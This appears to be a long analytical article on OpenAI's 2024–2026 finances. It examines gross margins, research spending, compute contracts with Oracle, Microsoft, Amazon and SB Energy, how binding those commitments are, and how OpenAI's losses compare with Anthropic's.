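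In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI again burned less cash than it lost, with an operating loss of about $7 billion before stock-based compensation and a cash burn of $3.7 billion. Microsoft's filing suggests that unpaid bills are one reason. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion by the end of June, about $2.3 billion more than at the end of 2025, Prior reports. The debt grew mostly because OpenAI was buying more, not because it was struggling to pay, since it equaled about two and a half months of Microsoft's charges in December and three months in June.

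Still, paying late helps only while purchases keep growing. Suppose a company pays for compute a quarter late, and buys $1 billion of it in one quarter and $2 billion in each of the next two. In the second quarter it records a cost of $2 billion but pays $1 billion. In the third it records and pays $2 billion, so its costs and payments are equal. OpenAI expected its cash burn to catch up, since its June forecast of $25 billion for 2026 implied an average of about $7 billion in each of the remaining quarters.

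### Does OpenAI make money from serving customers?

On the most favourable reading of the accounts, OpenAI already has a profitable product and loses money because it is investing in future models. The table separates the product from that investment by subtracting research costs last. Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of serving customers. For the first quarter of 2026, the marketing and administration figure is the part of the operating loss that the reported costs don't explain.

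| $bn | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 5.7 |
| Cost of serving customers | 2.65 | 7.50 | 3.5 |
| Gross profit | 1.05 | 5.57 | 2.2 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% | 39% |
| Marketing and administration | 2.02 | 7.30 | about 2.9 |
| Loss before research | 0.97 | 1.73 | about 0.7 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 8.6 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 9.3 |

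In 2025, OpenAI took in $1.74 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving users, including those who pay nothing. Only 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users had a paid subscription in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界, and their payments have to cover the cost of everyone else. If a third of the $7.5 billion OpenAI spent on serving users in 2025 went on free users, which is a guess for illustration, the gross margin on paying customers would have been about 62%. But OpenAI can't drop its free users to reach that margin, because many subscribers start on the free version and advertisers pay to reach the people who stay on it.

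Microsoft's revenue share may also reduce OpenAI's reported gross profit. If OpenAI records the share as a cost of serving customers, it made up about $1.1 billion of the $3.5 billion in those costs in the first quarter of 2026, and the gross margin would have been about 59% without it. OpenAI would stop bearing this cost once its payments reached the cap, or when the arrangement ends in 2030.

Most, but not all, of OpenAI's 2025 operating loss was investment in research. Research spending equaled 92% of the loss. Without it, OpenAI would still have lost $1.7 billion, because gross profit didn't cover marketing and administration. The rest of the business may have reached break-even since. If research made up 57% of costs in the third quarter of 2026, as it did in the first, it cost about $13.4 billion, almost exactly the quarter's operating loss.

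OpenAI's gross margin fell by around five points at the start of 2026, to 39% in the first quarter. The margin for the whole of 2025 was 43%, including a weak first quarter of 33%, so the other nine months must have averaged about 44%. 龙 compares the first quarters of the two years and concludes that each unit of service was getting cheaper to provide. OpenAI has since cut the prices of two of its newest models, as CBINEWS reports. Lower prices reduce the margin unless the cost of running the models falls as fast.

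The main objection to calling OpenAI's research spending an investment is that the company can't stop it. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*, says OpenAI might become profitable by cutting its research and marketing budgets and by raising prices or finding new sources of revenue. But he says research would be the hardest to cut, because AI companies keep their customers only by having the best models. On this view, training is closer to a recurring operating expense than to a one-time investment.

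OpenAI's results this year partly support this objection. Its revenue jumped after it released new models in July and stopped growing after the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue with the help of its coding tool, Claude Code, and later some businesses looking for a cheaper alternative to Anthropic's Claude models moved to OpenAI, according to third-party data that 金融界 cites from the Journal. Price cuts and new products came at the same time as new models, so these episodes don't isolate the effect of model quality, but they show how quickly business customers can switch. Consumers may be slower to leave an app they use every day.

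Suppose OpenAI had stopped all research and marketing at the end of 2025, and its revenue had held steady for one year and then halved every year. If its gross margin and administrative costs had stayed the same, it would have made an operating profit of about $4.0 billion in the first year and $1.2 billion in the second, and then a small loss. The total would be about $5 billion, compared with the $27 billion it had spent on research in the previous two years. A slower decline would bring in more, but OpenAI would recover what it had already spent only if customers stayed for many years without better models.

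A fairer test of the investment argument is whether each generation of models earns back the cost of its research. Nobody outside OpenAI can match costs to models exactly, but comparing each year's gross profit with the previous year's research spending gives a rough idea. OpenAI spent $7.8 billion on research in 2024 and made $5.6 billion of gross profit in 2025, or 71% of that spending. It spent $19.2 billion on research in 2025. If it books $35 billion of revenue in 2026 at a 39% gross margin, its gross profit will be about $13.7 billion, again 71% of the previous year's research spending.

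On that measure, the models don't yet earn back their development costs, even before counting marketing and administration. The one-year lag may be too strict, because some research stays useful for longer than a year and some of the spending is on products OpenAI hasn't released yet. But the ratio will improve only if gross profit grows faster than research spending, and in the first quarter of 2026 gross profit was about 60% above its 2025 quarterly average while research spending was about 80% above.

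## How much compute has OpenAI pledged to buy, and how binding are the pledges?

Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. That is more than the $35 billion to $36 billion of revenue that OpenAI has forecast for this year. By November 2026 OpenAI had signed contracts with a face value of about $730 billion, and in a July presentation it put its planned spending through 2030 at about $856 billion. Outsiders can't tell how much of this OpenAI would still owe if it needed less compute, because neither the company nor its suppliers have published the cancellation terms of its largest contracts.

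### From $1.4 trillion to $856 billion

In late 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to infrastructure. In February 2026 the company told investors that its compute costs could approach $600 billion by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*, which cites CNBC.

Part of the drop from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion arises because the two totals cover different years. In November 2025, HSBC analysts estimated that OpenAI's cloud and infrastructure costs would total $792 billion through 2030 and that its compute commitments would reach $1.4 trillion by 2033 (Fortune, 2025). If both figures count the same things, about $608 billion of the $1.4 trillion fell after 2030. Ending the count three years earlier would then account for about three-quarters of the $800 billion drop, and OpenAI's plans through 2030 would have shrunk by about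 $190 billion, or a quarter.

HSBC described the $1.4 trillion as Altman's plan. "Plan" is more accurate than "commitments" because the cloud contracts OpenAI had announced by then totaled only about $610 billion.

Planned spending then went back up. In July 2026 Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a new projection of $750 billion by 2030. In September the Financial Times described a presentation that OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal, with about $856 billion of spending from 2026 to 2030. That is 43% above the February target, as Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, calculates. (The same presentation forecast slightly less cash burn than before, because OpenAI expects partners to finance much of the building.)

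| When reported | Total ($bn) | Years covered | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | 1,400 | To 2033 | Altman's infrastructure plan |
| February 2026 | about 600 | To 2030 | Compute |
| July 2026 | 750 | To 2030 | Compute |
| September 2026 | about 856 | 2026 to 2030 | Compute and infrastructure |

The increase since February can't be due to a longer period, because all three later totals stop at 2030. The February figure might include some spending from 2025, but OpenAI spent only about $17 billion on compute that year.

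A change of definition probably explains much of the difference between the two July figures, $750 billion and $856 billion. Stan warns that the larger one includes "infrastructure", while the February target covered compute alone. OpenAI also had a reason to show a supplier how much it might buy.

The increase from $600 billion to $750 billion looks more like a real expansion. Hess writes that OpenAI wanted the extra compute to give its models an edge over competitors, and the timing of one large purchase fits the increase. On 27 February, a week after the reports of the $600 billion target, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The research firm Bernstein now puts OpenAI's agreements with Amazon at about $138 billion, according to 杨's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (2026), which is $100 billion more than the Amazon contract OpenAI had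 announced in 2025.

If OpenAI pays the extra $100 billion evenly over eight years, it will have paid about $60 billion by the end of 2030. The February target may already have included that $60 billion, since OpenAI must have been negotiating with Amazon by then. Even if it didn't, about $90 billion of the $150 billion increase comes from somewhere else, either unannounced purchases or earlier delivery of compute OpenAI had already ordered.

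### The main signed agreements

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), the best public tally of OpenAI's contracts, put them at $730.4 billion on 14 November. It counts contracts at face value, using the upper limit where there is one. Five cloud suppliers account for the whole sum. The table adds OpenAI's lease in Ohio, which AIStockWire leaves out of its total.

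| Supplier | Amount ($bn) | Length and start | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | about 300 | Reportedly five years from 2027 | Press and analysts' reports; Oracle doesn't name the customer |
| Microsoft | about 250 | Agreed in October 2025; length undisclosed | The companies' announcements |
| Amazon | about 138 | First $38bn over seven years from late 2025; later part unclear | OpenAI's announcement for the first part, Bernstein for the total |
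| CoreWeave | up to 22.4 | Through 2029 | Press and analysts' reports |
| Cerebras | about 20 | Not reported | Remainder in AIStockWire's tally |
| SB Energy (Ohio) | about 390, estimated | 20 years, in stages from 2028 | Announcements by OpenAI and Nvidia; SB Energy's prospectus |

The Oracle contract is usually described as worth $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031, as in Capacity's report. In June 2025, Oracle told the SEC only that it had signed a contract worth more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year, which begins in June 2027. It did not name the customer, as Cape Fear Advisors point out in *Oracle, Adding It Up*. If the customer was OpenAI, the companies may have enlarged the deal later, or payments may start at $30 billion a year and rise.

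Oracle reported $638 billion in remaining performance obligations across all its customers at the end of May 2026. This is revenue under contract that it hasn't yet earned. Bank of America analysts estimated that OpenAI accounts for more than half, according to SiliconANGLE. Half would be $319 billion, so the estimate fits a contract of about $300 billion.

OpenAI agreed to buy an "incremental" $250 billion of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The venture investor Tunguz estimates that this spending will be spread over six years. His estimate is reasonable, because Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate $250 billion would last a little over six years.

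The first Amazon contract is better documented. OpenAI announced it as a $38 billion deal and said it would start using Amazon's computers immediately and expand its use over seven years.

In the newest of its large agreements, made on 17 August 2026, OpenAI will rent a whole campus in Pike County, Ohio, from SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Reports give the site's size as either 10 or 8 gigawatts because SB Energy and SoftBank will build at least 10 gigawatts of power generation to support 8 gigawatts of computing equipment (NVIDIA, 2026). OpenAI (2026) expects the first 0.8 gigawatts in 2028 and construction to continue through 2032. The agreement consists of 17 separate leases, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. A smaller SB Energy site for OpenAI, in Milam County, Texas, is already under construction.

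None of the companies announced the rent, but SB Energy's prospectus allows a rough estimate. The company has a backlog (expected revenue from signed contracts) of $439 billion, including $430 billion from data centres, Latitude Media reports. The Ohio campus accounts for 8.0 of its 8.8 contracted gigawatts, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026). If rent per gigawatt is the same at every site, Ohio's share is about $390 billion over 20 years, or a little under $20 billion a year once the campus is full.

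The SB Energy backlog is a weak number. The company calls it "a hypothetical estimate" and expects to record only about $1 billion of it within 24 months, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

The rent also excludes the servers and chips, which are the most expensive part of an AI data centre and which the customer provides. SB Energy provides the building, power and racks. Filling the campus once would bring Nvidia between $150 billion and $200 billion, according to DataCenterNews. AI chips age much faster than buildings, so a 20-year lease would probably need several generations of them. With a new set every five years at the same price, the chips would cost $600 billion to $800 billion, up to twice the rent.

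### Counting the same chips twice

OpenAI rents most of its compute from other companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. It has also announced deals with chip makers for 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, 10 gigawatts of chips it is designing with Broadcom, and at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, which Salian describes in *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce ‘the Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History’*. If a cloud company buys these chips and rents them to OpenAI, the rent already covers their cost.

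Adding chip deals to cloud contracts can count the same chips twice. Suppose a cloud company builds a one-gigawatt data centre for $50 billion, including $35 billion for chips, and rents it to OpenAI for $65 billion over five years. The chip deal and the cloud contract add up to $100 billion, but OpenAI pays only $65 billion because the rent already covers the chips.

In the autumn of 2025, several outlets reported that OpenAI had signed $1 trillion of deals, a total that probably counts some capacity twice. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* adds up agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave for more than 20 gigawatts and multiplies by about $50 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia and AMD account for 16 of those gigawatts, and any of their chips that Oracle or CoreWeave install for OpenAI are counted twice. The total is also based on what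 data centres cost to build, whereas OpenAI pays rent, spread over years, after each one opens.

Tunguz put OpenAI's compute commitments for 2025 to 2035 at $1.15 trillion. OpenAI's four cloud contracts at the time came to about $610 billion, so the chip deals presumably accounted for the other $540 billion. No company had published a price for the largest chip deal, with Broadcom. Tunguz estimated it at $350 billion by multiplying 10 gigawatts by an industry benchmark of $35 billion per gigawatt.

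But the overlap is probably smaller than $540 billion. Oracle said in June 2026 that most of the recent growth in its backlog came from customers who had paid for chips in advance or supplied their own, according to ERP Today's *Oracle’s Q4 2026 Earnings Call*. A customer who supplies its own chips pays the chip maker and the cloud company separately, so both payments belong in the total. Oracle didn't say whether OpenAI was one of these customers.

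AIStockWire's $730.4 billion total avoids double counting by leaving out the chip makers. It also lists leases in a separate table, because a tenant often resells leased space as cloud computing and the same capacity could then be counted twice. That caution makes sense for most leases but not for the Ohio one, because OpenAI plans to use the space itself. With the estimated Ohio rent included, OpenAI's signed agreements come to about $1.1 trillion, excluding chips for the Ohio site. This is more than the $856 billion in its July presentation, but the presentation stops at 2030 and the Ohio lease runs to about 2050.

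### What OpenAI would owe if it needed less compute

OpenAI revised its planned spending at least twice in 2026. Most of its signed contracts are harder to change than those plans, and how much harder depends on the contracts' terms.

A contract with a minimum payment requires the customer to pay even for compute it doesn't use. Anthropic has such contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and its public filing sets out the terms. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts, about two-thirds of the total, as non-cancellable. But Anthropic can end any of the three supplier contracts if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and doesn't fix the problem, and it can drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver.

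A cap limits what a customer can spend without obliging it to spend anything. Bernstein says CoreWeave's $22.4 billion contract with OpenAI is such a cap, not guaranteed revenue.

Many contracts also deliver compute in stages, and the customer pays for each stage as it opens. OpenAI says that in Ohio it "will begin paying only as completed capacity becomes available for lease". If SB Energy finishes a building late, OpenAI starts paying for it late, and if SB Energy never finishes it, OpenAI owes no rent. When SB Energy filed in November, it had no data centre in operation and had not started building in Ohio, and it warns investors that its projects may never be completed. The later stages need new gas power plants, new transmission lines, permits and financing.

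Hardly any of OpenAI's cancellation terms are public. AIStockWire found no statement on whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its contracts, which is 94% of the total and equals the sum of the Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon deals. AIStockWire adds that the lack of a statement doesn't mean OpenAI can cancel those contracts. OpenAI can partly cancel the other $42.4 billion of contracts, with CoreWeave and Cerebras.

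Oracle's accounts give some indication of how binding OpenAI's largest contract is. Under American accounting rules, a supplier's remaining performance obligations generally exclude any period that the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. If Bank of America is right that OpenAI makes up more than half of Oracle's total, Oracle has judged that OpenAI couldn't cancel most of its $300 billion commitment without such a penalty. Oracle still has to deliver the compute before OpenAI owes the money.

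An SEC filing by Nvidia, which has guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent in Ohio, up to $105 billion, contains a similar clue. One event that ends the guarantee is "the termination of the applicable lease by OpenAI in accordance with its terms", as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. So OpenAI can end the leases under some conditions, though Nvidia doesn't describe them or the price. If OpenAI simply stopped paying, it would still owe money, because it has agreed to repay Nvidia for covering SB Energy's shortfall under the guarantee.

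Reported sums can also shrink before a deal is final. Nvidia's guarantee is $145 billion smaller than earlier reports suggested, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that Nvidia signed a letter of intent in 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as its systems came into use, but bought a $30 billion stake instead in early 2026. A letter of intent usually binds neither side to the main deal, so chip agreements announced in this form are closer to plans than to contracts.

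OpenAI and a supplier can renegotiate even a firm contract if both want to, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with their revenue-share terms in April 2026. A supplier that can easily rent the same computers to someone else may let OpenAI leave on good terms, but one that borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI has more reason to insist on payment.

### The claim that OpenAI can't cancel $665 billion

Some accounts put OpenAI's non-cancellable commitments at about $665 billion, a figure from The Information, which reviewed OpenAI's financial statements for 31 March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* describes the $665 billion as "purchase commitments" and also lists zero debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. As far as is known, the statements were unaudited. The commitments cover chips, power and data-centre space from Microsoft,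 Oracle, Amazon and others, according to Augment.

A company can have $665 billion of purchase commitments and no debt. Sean (2026) writes in *Purchase Commitments, Explained* that a purchase commitment stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. The $6.0 billion that OpenAI owed Microsoft at the end of June belongs on the balance sheet because Microsoft had already provided the service.

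The $665 billion figure is plausible. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon were worth $688 billion when signed, and OpenAI had begun to use some of them by the end of March. To leave $665 billion, it would have had to use $23 billion by then. That is probably too much for the time that had passed, since Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the whole year to June, but the contracts' original total is still close to $665 billion.

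However, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that $665 billion was OpenAI's forecast of compute spending through 2030 before it raised the forecast to $750 billion. A forecast includes purchases that OpenAI hasn't signed for and leaves out payments due after 2030, so there is no reason to expect it to equal the value of signed contracts. The match may be a coincidence, or one of the figures may be mislabeled. The known contracts are large enough that $665 billion could well be a total of commitments, but that doesn't rule out a labeling error.

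The evidence that OpenAI's commitments are "non-cancellable" is weaker than the evidence for their amount. American companies often list purchases they can't cancel in the notes to their accounts, which may be why the word was applied to OpenAI's figure. But "purchase commitment" has no single meaning in practice, and Sean finds that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon all count theirs differently. An outsider would need the notes to OpenAI's accounts or the contracts to know how much of the $665 billion the company must pay.

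### Why timing matters more than the total

In November 2026, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler estimated that OpenAI's disclosed compute agreements would cost $614 billion through 2030, and that annual spending would peak at $184 billion in 2031. He assumed that every contract he had identified would run to plan. Delayed data centres, cancelled projects or changes in hardware purchases would reduce the spending or push it back.

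His estimate is $242 billion below the $856 billion in OpenAI's July presentation. Some of that difference may come from different definitions or undisclosed contracts. The rest is spending that OpenAI plans but hasn't signed for, which is the easiest part to cut.

Bernstein also appears to count agreements beyond those with AIStockWire's five suppliers, such as leases or chip purchases. Its figures for the years to 2030 and for 2031 add up to $798 billion, more than the full face value of the five suppliers' contracts.

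If the $614 billion begins with the $50 billion figure Brockman gave for 2026, the other $564 billion falls in the four years from 2027 to 2030, an average of $141 billion a year. The table shows one path that fits these numbers and another in which all growth after 2026 comes a year late. The amounts for 2027 to 2030 are invented.

| Year | To plan ($bn) | One year late ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- |
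| 2026 | 50 | 50 |
| 2027 | 100 | 50 |
| 2028 | 135 | 100 |
| 2029 | 155 | 135 |
| 2030 | 174 | 155 |
| Total through 2030 | 614 | 490 |
| 2031 | 184 | 174 |

A one-year delay takes $124 billion off the total through 2030 without OpenAI cancelling anything. Because spending is rising so steeply, bringing deliveries forward by a year adds more than $100 billion to that total. OpenAI could have raised its projection from $600 billion to $750 billion largely by speeding up purchases it already planned.

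The Ohio lease may cost OpenAI more in total than the Oracle contract, about $390 billion compared with about $300 billion, but its annual payments are smaller. The Ohio rent comes to less than $20 billion a year even when the campus is full, while the Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's current revenue pace of $50 billion. If capacity in Ohio grows evenly from 0.8 gigawatts in 2028 to 8 gigawatts in 2032, OpenAI will pay about $19 billion in rent there through 2030, or 5% of the total.

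The average of $60 billion a year is misleading for Oracle too. Oracle's cloud infrastructure business earned $5.8 billion from all its customers in the quarter to May 2026, or about $23 billion a year, and is unlikely to grow fast enough to supply OpenAI alone with $60 billion of compute in 2027. OpenAI's payments will probably start well below $60 billion a year and would then have to rise well above it to total $300 billion by 2031. That would fit Bernstein's projected peak in 2031.

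PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) argues that the company's $852 billion valuation rests on the single assumption that it will break even on cash before its infrastructure obligations peak. On Bernstein's schedule, OpenAI has about four years to do so. Late data centres would give it more time but leave it with less compute to sell.

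## How far has revenue growth narrowed the gap so far?

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost less per dollar of revenue than in 2025 or in either of the two previous quarters, but its total loss was larger than in either of those quarters. The table shows both results, with and without stock-based compensation. Costs are revenue plus the operating loss, and the loss per dollar is the loss divided by revenue.

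| Period | Revenue ($bn) | Operating loss ($bn) | Costs ($bn) | Loss per $1 of revenue | Adjusted loss ($bn) | Adjusted costs ($bn) | Adjusted loss per $1 of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 13.07 | 20.92 | 34.0 | $1.60 | not public | not public | not public |
| Q1 2026 | 5.7 | 9.3 | 15.0 | $1.63 | 7.0 | 12.7 | $1.22 |
| Q2 2026 | 6.7 | 12.3 | 19.0 | $1.84 | 10.1 | 16.8 | $1.50 |
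| Q3 2026 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 23.5 | $1.35 | 10.9 | 20.9 | $1.09 |
| Nine months of 2026 | 22.4 | 35.1 | 57.5 | $1.57 | 28.0 | 50.4 | $1.25 |

The adjusted loss for the first quarter is based on a margin of minus 122% that The Information reported. Zitron converted that margin into dollars in *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026*.

OpenAI made most of its progress in reducing losses relative to revenue before 2026. Its operating loss fell from 237% of revenue in 2024 to 160% in 2025, according to Financial Times figures in ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026). The ratio rose in the first two quarters of 2026 and fell in the third. Over those nine months, the loss was 157% of revenue, almost the same as in 2025.

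The adjusted figures probably show a similar trend. If stock-based compensation was about $6 billion in 2025, as its growth since then suggests, OpenAI's adjusted loss that year was about $15 billion, or $1.14 per dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, the adjusted loss was only slightly lower, at $1.09 per dollar of revenue.

### Why the loss grew while the loss per dollar fell

Between the second and third quarters, OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra cost (between $1.21 and $1.28, given rounding in the reported figures). Some of that extra cost probably went to research for future models rather than to serving new customers.

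OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion but fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). In the second quarter, OpenAI spent $2.50 for every dollar it earned. The additional revenue cost only $1.24 per dollar, which lowered the average to $2.09, but each new dollar still added 24 cents to the total loss.

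If every further dollar of revenue also came with $1.24 of cost, OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue would keep shrinking, but the company would never break even.

| Quarterly revenue ($bn) | Adjusted loss ($bn) | Loss per $1 of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.9 | $1.09 |
| 20 | 13.3 | $0.67 |
| 40 | 18.1 | $0.45 |
| 100 | 32.5 | $0.33 |

Loss per dollar of revenue is useful for comparing companies of different sizes, or the same company at different times. The total loss is a better guide to how much money OpenAI needs from investors and lenders, although cash burn measures that more directly. Growth reduces the total loss and brings break-even closer only when each extra dollar of revenue adds less than $1 in costs.

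In the second quarter, revenue rose by $1.0 billion and adjusted costs by about $4.1 billion, or about $4 of added costs for each added dollar of revenue. Adjusted costs rose by almost the same amount in the third quarter, so that quarter's improvement came from faster revenue growth.

### What if costs stopped rising?

If costs stayed at their third-quarter level, OpenAI would need about $84 billion in annual revenue to break even, based on adjusted costs of $20.9 billion a quarter. Including stock-based compensation, it would need about $94 billion.

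| Annualised revenue | Shortfall against adjusted costs ($bn) | Shortfall including stock-based compensation ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $40bn, the third-quarter average | 44 | 54 |
| $50bn, the pace at the end of September and of November | 34 | 44 |
| $70bn, OpenAI's target for the end of December | 14 | 24 |

OpenAI will probably miss its $70 billion revenue target, and even that much would not have covered its costs as of the summer. From $50 billion, revenue would have to grow by 67% to cover adjusted costs and by 88% to cover all costs.

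The $50 billion row makes OpenAI look closer to break-even than it was in September, because the revenue figure is more recent than the cost figure. OpenAI calculates its pace by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, while the costs are averaged over July, August and September. If adjusted costs were rising steadily by $4.1 billion a quarter, they would have reached an annual rate of about $92 billion by the end of September. The shortfall would then have been about $42 billion, only slightly less than the $44 billion for the whole quarter.

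A bigger problem is that serving customers costs more as sales grow. In the first quarter, the latest for which its gross margin is public, OpenAI spent 61 cents serving users for every dollar of revenue. If new revenue cost that much to serve and all other costs stayed fixed, OpenAI would need about $152 billion a year in revenue to cover its adjusted costs. The 61 cents includes the cost of free users, so new paying customers may cost less to serve. At 40 cents per dollar of new revenue, OpenAI would break even at about $113 billion a year.

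OpenAI's revenue is running about a year behind its costs. Its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion exceeded its 2024 costs of $12.48 billion, and the $35 billion it expects for 2026 would slightly exceed its 2025 costs of $34 billion. But costs nearly tripled in 2025, and they had already reached $57.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If fourth-quarter costs only match the third quarter's, OpenAI would need about $81 billion of revenue in 2027 to match its 2026 costs.

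### Does every leading AI company lose this much?

Anthropic, which also trains some of the most capable AI models, has reported much smaller operating losses than OpenAI. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the quarterly figures from the updated prospectus of 2 November, which are unaudited, like OpenAI's.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
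| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue ($bn) | 10.0 | 16.96 |
| Costs ($bn) | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Operating loss ($bn) | 13.5 | 0.57 |
| Operating loss per $1 of revenue | $1.35 | $0.03 |
| Adjusted operating result ($bn) | −10.9 | +2.5 |
| Extra cost per extra $1 of revenue | $1.36 | $1.29 |
| Extra cost per extra $1 of revenue, adjusted | $1.24 | $0.95 |

Anthropic's adjusted result excludes both stock-based compensation and charitable contributions. The quarter included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion after deducting stock-based compensation.

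Anthropic's gross counting hardly affects this comparison. Net counting would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 6% to 10%, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), which would lower third-quarter revenue to between $15.3 billion and $15.9 billion. Costs would fall by the same amount, so the operating loss would still be $567 million, or about 4 cents per dollar of revenue. Counting OpenAI's sales gross instead would raise its revenue to about $14 billion and reduce its adjusted loss to about 78 cents per dollar.

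Measured on a net basis, OpenAI's revenue was $5 billion to $6 billion lower than Anthropic's, and its spending was $7 billion to $8 billion higher. The higher spending therefore accounts for a little over half of the difference between their losses, and the lower revenue for the rest.

Free users can't explain most of OpenAI's loss. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $3.5 billion on serving all its users, paying and free, and its operating loss was $9.3 billion. Free users may still be part of the reason its costs are higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from customers who pay by use in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

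Research spending matters more. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development in the first quarter, more than Anthropic's total costs of about $6.4 billion. The Anthropic figure comes from subtracting its second-quarter results from the first-half figures that Rijo reports. By the summer, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI.

A company can therefore build leading models without losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Anthropic is only one company, and it had an operating profit in only one of the three quarters. OpenAI might not have achieved the same results by spending less, because Anthropic's revenue grew unusually fast, rising 144% in the second quarter, a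 rate no company can plan on.

Anthropic's costs also almost tripled between the first and third quarters, partly because it had too little compute and spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and buying at short notice is more expensive (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). The company expects to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

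That cheaper capacity comes with large commitments. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with $447.5 billion due through 2030 and almost all the rest by 2045. About $213.8 billion is in agreements that carry termination rights or depend on conditions not yet met. Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under other agreements that don't fix an amount.

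Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in committed payments over the 12 months from the end of September, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. Without more growth, those payments alone would exceed its revenue.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's margins could suffer if demand slows, because its customers can leave at any time and its compute bills would remain. If Anthropic's revenue fell by 20% from the third-quarter level and its costs didn't change, it would lose about $16 billion a year, or 29 cents per dollar of revenue. That is still less than a quarter of OpenAI's loss of $1.35 per dollar of revenue.

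### Two readings of OpenAI's third quarter

On a favourable reading, OpenAI's revenue has started to catch up with its costs. Revenue rose 49% in the third quarter while adjusted costs rose 24%. In the second quarter, revenue rose 18% and adjusted costs rose about 33%. The third-quarter growth came despite what The Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts", so use of OpenAI's models probably grew even faster than revenue. OpenAI's revenue also grew slightly faster than Anthropic's, which rose 47%.

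Demand from businesses is the best evidence that the growth could last. Brockman said that OpenAI's business revenue doubled during the quarter and now makes up more than half of the total. If it doubled from $2.5 billion to $5 billion in the quarterly accounts, businesses supplied about three-quarters of OpenAI's growth. He may have meant the annualised pace, in which case their share of the growth in booked revenue would be different. OpenAI has dropped some projects, including a video app, and put more money into Codex, according to The Information's reporting in 金融界. Advertising contributed little, with annualised revenue of $1 billion in August, or about $250 million a quarter.

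Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reads the growth unfavourably, stressing that the loss rose in a quarter when revenue grew by about half. He also treats the $50 billion pace as a $20 billion shortfall from the earlier $70 billion figure, but the earlier figure was higher because it counted revenue gross.

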